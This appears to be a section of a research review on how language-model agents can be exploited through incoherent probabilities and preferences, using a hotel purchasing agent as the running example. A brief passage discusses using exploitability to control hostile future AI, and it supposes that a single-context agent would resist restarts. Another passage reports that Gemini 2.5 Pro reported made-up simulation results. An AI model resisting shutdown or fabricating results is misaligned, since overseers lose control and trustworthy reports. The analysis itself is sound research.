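The "never" in Goldstein's title depends on the third step. If one view has more than half the weight, greedy selection follows it on every question, so the answers agree with one another. Goldstein expects models to be less certain than that, but he concedes that the frequency of conflicting choices depends on how uncertain they are and how much their competing rankings differ.

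### Memory, training and tools

The example also assumes that each question goes to a new instance. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers. Once it has said 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday, a capable model may treat 70% as the only possible answer for the two days together. Goldstein accepts that the model could in principle be consistent in this case. He compares this to resolute choice, since the model sticks to what it has already chosen. On this view, a single model can produce many agents, each lasting only as long as its context. The hotel agent's consistency would then depend on the notes passed between its daily sessions.

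Some researchers look for coherent beliefs inside models, for example by training a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how likely a sentence is to be true. Goldstein replies that these internal states do not work as beliefs, because the model does not combine them with desires to calculate what each action is worth. The hotel's manager does not need to settle this dispute, because a wholesaler trades on what the agent writes, and consistency inside the model prevents losses only if it makes the output consistent.

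A model could also give up semantic coherence. If it gives Monday and Tuesday a probability of 0.4 each, it answers "no" to both. Coherence requires it to give "Monday or Tuesday" a probability of 0.8 and so answer "yes", but it could be made to answer "no" instead. Goldstein leaves open whether this could work across a whole language. He expects it to make the model worse at predicting text, since people who accept "Monday" generally accept "Monday or Tuesday" too. Alternatively, the model could be certain of its answers to questions about likelihood, but Goldstein objects that training penalises extreme predictions.

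That objection fits a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train models further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. Goldstein mentions training on human preferences but sets it aside as irrelevant, because the model still produces its output from word probabilities. This seems too quick, since his example needs those probabilities to be spread out, and further training can concentrate them. A model trained to answer 21%, 25% and 46% would be coherent on these questions while still choosing one word at a time. Such training doesn't guarantee coherence on other questions, so a trained model's consistency has to be measured.

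Goldstein does not discuss models that reason before answering. Such a model adds its written reasoning to its context, so it could list the three views and average them. This helps within one answer, but two instances may start from different views and reach different averages.

Calculating tools can do more. The scaffold could ask the model once for the chances of Monday, Tuesday and a later day, scale them to add up to one, and have ordinary software price every bet from the stored figures. It could also store one ranking of contracts and reject any swap for a lower-ranked contract. The model might still give inconsistent answers if someone questioned it separately, but the wholesaler could not trade on them. The agent could still make a mistake before the calculation, for instance by treating "arrives by Friday" and "does not miss the Friday deadline" as different events.

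Goldstein's result therefore applies to how a model answers isolated prompts. It applies to a whole agent only if the scaffold turns those answers directly into trades.

### Exploitability as a safety measure

If Goldstein is right, systems built on next-word prediction cannot become the expected-utility maximisers that some writers on AI predict. He also suggests that people could use this weakness to control them. He imagines that by 2040 language models outperform humans at every task, control large resources and begin to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's. People could then drain those resources by repeatedly offering the models the same circle of trades. He thinks this would work, at least at first, even if the models knew about the scheme, because they would still act through their word probabilities.

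The main difficulty, as Goldstein notes, is that a system that can see its earlier answers can choose consistently. He therefore suggests that models with short contexts may be safer. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, Sydney, after the chatbot threatened users during long ones. But an agent that exists only within a single context has reason to resist a restart, since its successor may not share its goals.

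The proposal has other problems. A system that outperforms people at everything could presumably record its trades and write a short program to reject any that lead back to where it started. It could also decline to trade with people it regards as opponents. Its developers would not be the only people able to exploit it, because a thief could use the same trades to drain a system that was working properly.

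### Sentences and their negations

In Goldstein's argument, the word probabilities respect meaning and the problem comes from how the model selects its answers. Asher and Bhar (2024) argue in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* that the probabilities themselves cannot respect meaning.

A language model divides a total probability of one among all the strings of words it could produce. A sentence and its negation are two of these strings, so their probabilities add up to less than one if any other string has some probability. The laws of probability require them to add up to exactly one. Every logical truth should also have a probability of one, but two separate strings cannot both have a probability of one. The model therefore gives different probabilities to some logically equivalent sentences.

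Asher and Bhar illustrate the consequence with a language of four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". The model in their example assigns probability 1/4 to each of p and q and 0 to not-p, which leaves at most 1/2 for "p or not-p". If the model bets at these probabilities, it will accept a bet against "p or not-p" when the odds are generous enough, and it is certain to lose that bet.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model would bet at these probabilities. The probability of a string measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, so it falls as sentences get longer and has little to do with whether they are true. A purchasing agent would normally answer a question such as "How likely is the linen to arrive on Monday?" Goldstein uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question, which can add up to one. Asher and Bhar also report a conversation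 in which ChatGPT bets badly, but it is poor evidence because they treat "not humid" and "dry and sunny" as equivalent, and a day can be neither humid nor sunny.

They also argue that longer chains of reasoning eventually go wrong, because a chain's probability falls with every step that is less than certain. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid and the model doesn't catch its mistakes, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error. But the probability of one exact chain also falls because a model can word the same valid argument in many ways, and this variation doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

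Their remedy is to treat "not" as an operation rather than as another word to process. A program calculates the probability of the negated sentence by subtracting the model's probability for the positive sentence from one. This raised the accuracy of models that are now old by 13% on one set of inference problems and by 91% on another, although the method struggles when several logical words interact. As with the stored delivery figures, the consistency comes from a calculation added to the model.

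### Resisting every efficient trader

No limited reasoner can meet the classic standard of avoiding every Dutch book. A bookmaker can exploit the reasoner just by knowing a logical fact that it doesn't, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a weaker standard that a computer program can satisfy.

Their reasoner posts a price every day for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders see the prices and may buy or sell, but only with strategies a computer can work out efficiently, meaning the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

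To judge a trader, the theory considers every value that its cash and shares could have, given what the process has proved so far:

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with the proofs available on day } n \right\}$$

T_i stands for the trades on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W marks every sentence true or false. The trader exploits the reasoner if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

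In the example Garrabrant and colleagues give, the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's position develops like this:

| Day | Total paid | Lowest possible value of shares | Net position at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 |

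Before the proof, the process has not ruled out that the sentence is false, so the trader could lose everything it has paid. From day 10 onwards, every share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's gain grows without limit. If the reasoner instead raised the price to $1 on day 101 and kept it there, the trader's profit would stop at $50 and would not count as exploitation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The traders' strategies must respond smoothly to price, so if a trader would buy a sentence at 40 cents and sell it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Each day, the program combines the trades of a growing number of traders into those of one "supertrader" and chooses prices that keep the supertrader from exploiting it.

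The prices need not be coherent on any particular day. A sentence and its negation might cost 98 cents together, and a trader who bought both would make a certain profit of 2 cents without knowing which was true, just as the linen counterparty profited from two wordings of the same delivery. But if that gap lasted forever, the trader could buy both every day and profit without limit, so the gap must eventually close. The prices become fully coherent only as the number of days goes to infinity.

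Garrabrant and colleagues say their program is not meant for practical use. It runs extremely slowly, and there is no general way to calculate how long its prices will take to become good. It also assigns probabilities without making decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do, and follows those whose predictions of high reward prove correct. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard.

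### From incoherence to a loss

For a business, freedom from exploitation in this sense is too weak a standard in one respect and too strict in another. A hotel whose agent lost $1 million before its prices improved would not count as exploited, because the loss was finite. But the theory also assumes that the reasoner must trade with everyone at its posted prices, while a purchasing agent can refuse an offer or ask for a margin.

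A small margin can make a small inconsistency harmless. An agent that assigns 51% to both a claim and its denial breaks even if it pays 50 cents instead of 51 for each $1 bet. In Goldstein's delivery example, the agent would need a margin of about $13.34 on each of the three bets to cover the $40 gap, and it would turn down many fair trades as a result. A realistic opponent therefore needs an inconsistency large enough to exceed the agent's margin and cover the opponent's own costs. The opponent also has to find that inconsistency and get the agent to make every trade needed to exploit it.

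Separate sessions make both tasks easier, because the wholesaler can keep trying new instances that have no record of its earlier attempts. If every instance had to check its trades against one shared ledger and one stored ranking, the wholesaler would earn nothing from the linen circle, even if the model gave thousands of inconsistent answers.

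## How inconsistent current models are when tested

A counterparty profits only when an agent's inconsistency is larger than its margin, so the size of the inconsistency matters. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this size for the probabilities stated by 15 models. They asked the models for forecasts of stock returns 365,100 times and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. Nobody traded on these forecasts, and the calculated profits are only a measure of incoherence.

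### The largest guaranteed profit

The test covered 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date between August and December 2025. The model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not the company's name. The returns were scaled to have a standard deviation of one. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1", excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked each question in a new session that had no access to the other questions or answers.

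For each set of answers, a program then solves

$$\ell_\infty(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \,\le\, 1}\;\; \min_{j}\;\; \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, and b_i is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative when the bettor sells the bet. M_ij is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum is the bettor's worst result for a given set of stakes, and the maximum is the highest this worst result can be across all allowed stakes. The stakes may add up to at most one unit, because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear programme, a type of problem computers solve routinely. Its answer, the arbitrage profit, is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

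In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The bettor spreads a total stake of $1 equally over the three events:

| Bet | Bettor's cash at the start |
|---|---|
| Buys a third of a $1 bet on "−1 to 0" | −$0.1333 |
| Buys a third of a $1 bet on "0 to 1" | −$0.1278 |
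| Sells a third of a $1 bet on "−1 to 1" | +$0.2722 |
| Total | +$0.0111 |

As in the earlier three-bet Dutch books, any payouts cancel out, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents per dollar staked in every case.

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest margin that would protect the agent. If the agent charges an extra cent per dollar staked on every bet, the bettor's guaranteed profit falls by a cent. A margin of 1.1 cents would have eliminated that profit in this example.

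The average arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar. The profit was at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least one cent on six of them. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. At the other end of the range, the average profit against Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.1994, or about 20 cents per dollar, which is as bad as giving both an event and its opposite a 70% probability.

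The other 13 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. Newer models are therefore not always more coherent. However, GPT-OSS-120B is an unusual benchmark. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed tests because early trials suggested that it was particularly coherent.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but comparing models on accuracy alone would miss a hundredfold difference in how much a bettor could extract from them. A model can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example if it is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

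Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models for consistency in 2025. According to Andrews and Sarkar, the tests checked selected relations between forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to one. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and showed how to adjust incoherent forecasts so that they improve on average across the events, whatever the outcomes. The linear programme goes further and detects any conflict among the forecasts for the events in the set.

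### Asking separately and asking together

Asking a model about an additional event never lowers the arbitrage profit available against it, because the bettor can always decline the new bet. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, the arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by an average of 0.0024 per dollar. Adding questions about several days together also raised it.

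The profit depends on how the questions are related as well as on how many there are. In a further test with eight events in each set, the profit was higher when some of the probabilities had to add up to another one in the set than when the events were more loosely related. A wholesaler would therefore do better to ask about Monday, Tuesday and "Monday or Tuesday" than about three unrelated deliveries.

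Most of the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities disappeared when it received all 14 questions in one query, and the rest was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the inconsistency, but pairing more loosely connected events increased it. The model can evidently give consistent probabilities when the prompt shows which ones have to be consistent with each other.

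*From Prompts to Posteriors* found much the same contrast in 30 scenarios about politics, economics, technology and social events, ten for each of the three faults described earlier (probabilities that don't add up, different answers to two wordings, and a narrower event rated more likely than a wider one). When each question was asked in a separate conversation, a bettor could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and fault. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These counts include very small conflicts. They also come from short conversations, so they are weak evidence about an agent whose earlier answer lies several hundred messages back.

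Irrelevant remarks had a surprisingly large effect on consistency. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes to the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes raised the arbitrage profit, some by about a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from a guess of 70% that the person admitted was uninformed. The 14 probabilities should be consistent with one another even if the person's optimism carries some information about the stock.

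Useful information could also make a model easier to exploit. Adding a news headline about the company raised the exploiter's profit considerably, as did telling the model to count past returns and start from their frequencies. Giving the model the calculated frequencies lowered the profit.

A wholesaler writes part of the purchasing agent's input, so it can add a cheerful remark to any question without lying or inserting a command. The experiment doesn't show that such a remark would produce a profitable trade. It used one model and one kind of forecast, and every question in a set included the same note. A wholesaler could add the remark to only some questions, which might produce a wider gap.

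### Revising probabilities after news

An agent's probabilities also have to change correctly when evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results so they add up to one.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this in ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory in which the agent has to identify a protein from measurements. The prompt states every probability the calculation needs. In one case, four proteins were equally likely at the start, and a measurement practically ruled out two of them. The correct probabilities for the other two were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to reply at once, but gave the correct figures when it could write out its reasoning first.

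Such an error could cost an agent money even if it never misjudged a price before the news. Suppose a counterparty sells it a $100 bet on the first protein for $96.70, which both sides can work out is a fair price, with a full refund if the measurement comes out differently from the one specified. If the measurement comes out as specified, the counterparty buys the bet back at the agent's new price of $64.30 and keeps $32.40, whichever protein it is. Otherwise, the counterparty refunds the $96.70 and loses nothing. This resembles the earlier example in which the hotel's agent changed its estimate of a delivery between Monday and Tuesday, except that here the change is an arithmetic mistake.

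A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact solution that a model can write out. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. In one example, it estimated a protein's probability at 84.7%, when the correct value was about 26.1%. With access to a programming environment, it ran the simulation and got 26.6%. This supports having a purchasing agent leave calculations to ordinary software, though the software only helps if the agent uses it.

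### Preference circles are rare

Circular preferences like those in the first section's linen example have proved hard to find in tests. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports a search for them in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old models. The 60,000 trials used pairs of gambles from earlier psychology experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 against an 8/24 chance of $4.75.

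Because a model may choose differently each time it is asked, the researchers tested forms of transitivity that allow for chance. Under one of them, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time. They found only 11 violations, all in versions that Meta had trained further for conversation, but 11 cases are too few to show that this training caused them.

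Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on investments that differed in expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Four models always chose transitively, and seven others did so in at least 95% of cases. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%, according to the results table, although the text gives 95.7% as the lowest score. If the table is right, Haiku failed in about one case in seven, which would give a seller many chances to exploit it.

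Circular preferences are also uncommon in people. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that they occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for random variation in the answers.

The transitivity scores somewhat overstate how consistent the models are, because Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders, which cancelled out any preference for a position. That is the right way to measure what a model prefers, but a seller decides which offer comes first. To measure the effect of position, they offered each model two identical investments, each labelled with a letter. On a scale from 0 (the model always picked the same letter) to 1 (it was equally likely to pick either), nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

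They point out that favoring the first-listed option does no harm when the options are identical, since the result is the same whichever one the model picks. But if an agent is choosing between two nearly identical linen contracts, A and B, a wholesaler might list B first and charge $1 to exchange A for it, then list A first and charge $1 to switch back. This works if the agent will pay more than $1 for whichever contract is listed first. The experiment did not test whether a model would pay, because its options carried no fees.

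Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed how strongly every model preferred one of the first two, although it should have made no difference. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of preference usually stayed the same and only its strength changed, so a worse third option is most likely to affect an agent's choice when the agent is close to indifferent between the first two.

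### Choosing one thing and pricing another

Conflicts are much more common when a model's choices are compared with the prices it puts on the same options. An experiment published in 2026 as work in progress used 25,920 calls to test four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) for preference reversals. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found these reversals in people in the 1970s. Their subjects often chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the large one.

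A small business, for example, might have to choose which of two potential customers to call first. Customer A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and customer B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling A, but in another session it sets a higher selling price on B. A is worth $240 on average and B $280, although the experiment's write-up describes them as equal in expected value. A cautious business may still reasonably prefer A, but it should then also put the higher price on A.

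The main test used 28 pairs of gambles. Separate sessions chose between the two gambles, priced the first and priced the second, ten times each. Let q be the share of sessions that chose the likelier prize, and r the chance that a price for the likelier prize, drawn from its sessions, was higher than one for the larger prize. The rate of inconsistency is then

$$I = q(1-r) + (1-q)\,r$$

If 80% of sessions chose the likelier prize but only 35% of the price comparisons favoured it, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%.

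The average rate was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The first figure alone proves little, since a model answering at random would score about 50%. The pattern of answers is better evidence, because random answers would have produced both kinds of inconsistency equally often. At the lowest settings, models chose the likelier prize but priced the larger one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%.

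The minimum disagreement possible under any matching of the choices with the prices is the difference between q and r. This minimum fell by 7.1 points, from 34.2% to 27.1%, when the models reasoned more, while the total rate fell by 17.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from inconsistency that chance could have produced. With ten answers per question, the minimum also contains some random error, but probably not enough to explain a figure of 27%.

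A counterparty could turn such a reversal into a money pump. Suppose, with hypothetical prices, that the agent values B at $260 and A at $200 but prefers A when it has to choose:

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | $200 |

The agent ends up with neither A nor B and has lost $60. The counterparty has both of them back and can start again.

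The experiment asked for selling prices, and an agent might refuse to buy at those prices. But if the agent already owns B, the counterparty can skip the first trade. The agent exchanges B for A and then sells A for $200, so it ends up giving up B for $200 even though its lowest selling price for B was $260.

Ford and colleagues found similar conflicts in the prices that models think a customer would pay. Their six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read descriptions of customers' preferences and then answered questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The questions tested the relation described in the first section, between what a model says two items are worth and the payment it says would make the customer indifferent to exchanging them. If U(x) is what item x is worth to the customer and p is its price, and U(y) and q are the same for item y, then that payment should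 be

$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

Each model answered each question 15 times in separate sessions. In 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, the stated values and the stated payment disagreed by more than sampling error could explain. They clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six comparisons, so most of the conflicts were about amounts. Such conflicts are enough to cause a loss, as the towel example in the first section showed.

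Ford and colleagues also looked for the item values that best fit all the answers. For flights and apartments, the remaining error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices. For hotel rooms, it averaged between 18.9% and 44.9%, or $104 to $247. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger error does not necessarily mean the models are worse at judging hotels. The test also assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the customer, which is not true for someone with a fixed budget.

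A seller can earn more by splitting an upgrade into small steps if a model's answers for the steps add up to more than its direct answer for the whole upgrade. Ford and colleagues compared the two amounts in a small additional test of four upgrades, using paths of 2, 8 or 16 steps. For every model, the average error was larger with 8 and 16 steps than with 2.

### Yes-or-no offers

The wording of an offer can produce a much larger gap. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on a tax that would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the tax in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000.

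In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the models for the highest tax the household should accept instead. This household earned $100,000, so the answers should have been higher if anything. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers were between $575 and $1,650, depending on the scenario, and GPT-4o mini's were between $400 and $1,200. A supplier who knew this would name a high price and ask for a yes or no, rather than ask the agent for an offer. The models may also lean towards "yes" because of the wording or the order of the options, which Alexander and Kling have not yet tested, but the supplier would benefit whatever the cause.

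The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better. They voted for the tax less often as it rose, and their willingness to pay was higher for richer households and for larger improvements. They passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, which excluded comparisons where both values exceeded $3,000. However, only the four older models had to name a maximum, so the newer ones were consistent within a single kind of question. The reversal experiment and Ford and colleagues found conflicts between kinds of question in models only slightly older.

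Consistent valuations can still be too high. At an income of $75,000, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about four times those from a survey of real households, and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Terra averaged about six times. An agent that overvalues everything would lose money to an honest seller, but because of bad judgment rather than inconsistency.

### What a counterparty could plan on

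A counterparty can prepare in advance to exploit an inconsistency that is the same every time. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds. Averaging the rounds can't increase the arbitrage profit, and here it reduced the profit only modestly because there was little random variation to remove. Anyone can download this model, so a counterparty could question its own copy in private and find the profitable bets before approaching an agent that runs on it.

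Ford and colleagues separate the lasting part of an inconsistency from the random part explicitly. In their analysis, the answer to question c on the i-th attempt is

$$Y^i(c) = m_c(U^\star) + \delta(c) + \varepsilon^i(c)$$

The first term is the answer implied by the best-fitting item values. The second, δ, is a discrepancy that stays the same on every attempt, and ε is random variation between attempts. Averaging over 100 attempts instead of 15 would shrink the effect of ε but not of δ.

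Ford and colleagues divided each model's answers into nine groups and tested whether a single set of values could explain each group. Five models failed in all nine. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, yet it had the largest average error for hotel rooms, at 44.9% of the price. Its answers probably varied so much that 15 attempts were not enough to distinguish a lasting conflict from random variation. A wholesaler would have the same trouble predicting which trades Qwen would accept.

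A wholesaler can still exploit random variation by repeating a refused offer to new instances until one accepts. But this takes many attempts, and each one takes time and risks attracting attention. The principal can also remove much of the variation by asking the model several times and averaging the answers, although averaging does not reduce δ.

Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to classify. Alexander and Kling found that letting a model reason before naming a maximum tax, instead of replying with only an amount, multiplied the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.8 and those of GPT-4o by 2.3. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) reports more stable behaviour. It measured how models weigh money now against more money later, and the result changed little across 36 versions of the prompt. Among the models tested, which were released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer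 ones generally made more coherent choices. The two findings are compatible, because a score that combines many choices can remain steady while individual answers change, and small changes of wording may matter less than whether the model reasons first.

When a model's answers depend on the prompt, the counterparty's advantage depends on who controls the parts of the prompt that affect them. The hotel's private instructions to its agent may change the answers enough to spoil a plan that worked on the wholesaler's own copy of the model. But the wholesaler decides which contract to list first, whether to add a poor third offer, and whether to ask the agent to name a price or to accept one. It can test these choices on its own copy under many plausible instructions and keep the ones that work under most of them.

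## Experiments in which an opponent seeks a profit

The tests in the previous section calculated what a bettor or seller could have gained from models' answers to questions. In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) connect such answers directly to losses. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they observe that incoherent probabilities and circular preferences make language models directly exploitable, because an opponent can use these inconsistencies to build Dutch books and money pumps. In their subtitle, they promise to rectify these weaknesses "through rationality".

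By the first section's test, any loss to such a scheme is due entirely to inconsistency, so making all of an agent's answers consistent would prevent it. If a repair covered only some questions, an opponent could still exploit the agent with trades based on the others.

Other experiments let the opponent earn money however it can, not only through Dutch books and money pumps, so researchers have to work out afterwards what caused the agent's loss.

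### Predicting an agent's next move

Suppose a hotel's agent must order sheets each week on either Monday or Thursday, without knowing the prices. The wholesaler decides in advance which day to charge $1,000 and which day to charge $1,100 for the same sheets. If the agent always orders on Monday, the wholesaler can charge the higher price that day and earn an extra $100 every week. If the agent tosses a coin to choose the day, it pays $1,050 on average, whichever day is more expensive.

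An agent that always orders on Monday may have perfectly consistent preferences. It loses money because the wholesaler can predict what it will do. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured this weakness with a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wants the choices to match and Column wants them to differ. In one version, the prizes are:

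| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column can expect these prizes, in dollars:

$$\text{Left: } 10p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 10p \qquad\quad \text{Right: } 20p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 10p$$

The two are equal when p is one half, and Column then earns $15 on average from either choice. At any other value of p, one of Column's choices earns more than $15, so Row can protect itself only by playing Top exactly half the time. Row's $80 prize doesn't appear in the calculation, so changing its size should not change how Row plays.

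The same calculation for the other player shows that Column should play Left one time in eight, which holds Row to an average of $18.75. These two sets of probabilities form the game's equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing alone. Foster also used versions in which Row's largest prize was two or four times the basic $10 instead of eight, and versions with basic prizes of $100 and $1,000.

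Six models played both roles: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). The models made each decision in a new session, and the prizes were hypothetical. The prompt listed every prize but contained no instruction to randomise or to maximise earnings.

When the models reasoned before answering, a prize eight times the basic one led them to choose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. In a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96% of the human subjects also chose Top in an equivalent game. A Column player who expects Top plays Right every time and earns almost $20 a game instead of $15.

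A predictable Column player can lose more. In the eightfold version, Nemotron chose Left in 46.9% of its replies, compared with an equilibrium share of 12.5%. In the game above, an opponent who always played Top against Nemotron would earn about $42.80 on average, instead of $18.75 at equilibrium. As Column, Nemotron also picked the action listed first in the prompt in 95.5% of its replies, so an opponent who knew the order could earn even more.

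### How much a fitted opponent gains

To estimate what an opponent could earn, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half. A program used the first half to find the opponent's most profitable action and the second half to calculate what that action would have earned. If the program had used the same replies for both steps, it would have counted chance patterns as profit. Against a player at equilibrium, both of the opponent's actions earn the same on average, so the expected gain is zero and an estimate can be slightly negative.

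Foster repeated the test after giving the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could use the tool to simulate a fair coin toss, for example by playing Top if the number was below 0.5. The gains below are percentages of what the opponent would earn at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool |
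|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

No live opponent played these games, and Foster defined the analysis after reading the replies. The calculation also assumes that the opponent has seen the model answer the same prompt, with the options in the same order. This assumption is realistic for a wholesaler that writes the offer and can practise on its own copy of the model, but less realistic for a wholesaler that cannot see the agent's instructions.

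With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were indistinguishable from zero in this experiment. This does not show that the two models are safe. Foster collected only ten replies to each prompt from each model, and an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities might still gain up to 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

### Why the models did not randomise

The models' replies usually showed knowledge of the theory. Foster read 68 of them, and in every one from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out, or tried to work out, the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would toss a coin at equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

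This argument is reasonable for a single game, because Top and Bottom earn the same if the opponent plays its equilibrium mix. But other instances given the same prompt reason the same way. Gemma received 72 different prompts as Row in the versions with the larger prizes, and for 65 of them it chose Top all 40 times.

An agent's choices can be predictable even when their average is correct. When Row's largest prize was only twice the basic one, the models chose Top about half the time, which is the correct share. But they nearly always chose the action listed first, and Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts. Gemma chose the first action in all 1,440 replies, so a counterparty who saw the order of the options could predict every choice it made, even though its overall share would suggest to a manager that it was choosing at random.

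Foster also tested whether the models could follow given probabilities without an opponent. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a probability of, say, one in ten, and the other letter otherwise. A hotel manager might similarly tell an agent to inspect one delivery in ten, so that suppliers cannot predict which ones it will check. Without the tool, five of the six models never chose the one-in-ten letter, and Nemotron chose it in 2.1% of its replies. A supplier who knew this would have little reason to fear an inspection. With the tool, the models chose the letter in 7.5% to 11.7% of their replies, about as close to 10% as could be expected from the number of replies.

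When the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six instead switched letters 80% to 99% of the time in runs of ten decisions with equal probabilities. All 48 of Gemma's runs contained exactly five of each letter, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices could have named the tenth. Memory helps an agent avoid a circle of trades, but it does not make the agent harder to predict.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, didn't solve the problem either. It pushed the choices towards an even split, which is right for Row but wrong for Column whenever Row's largest prize is more than twice the basic one.

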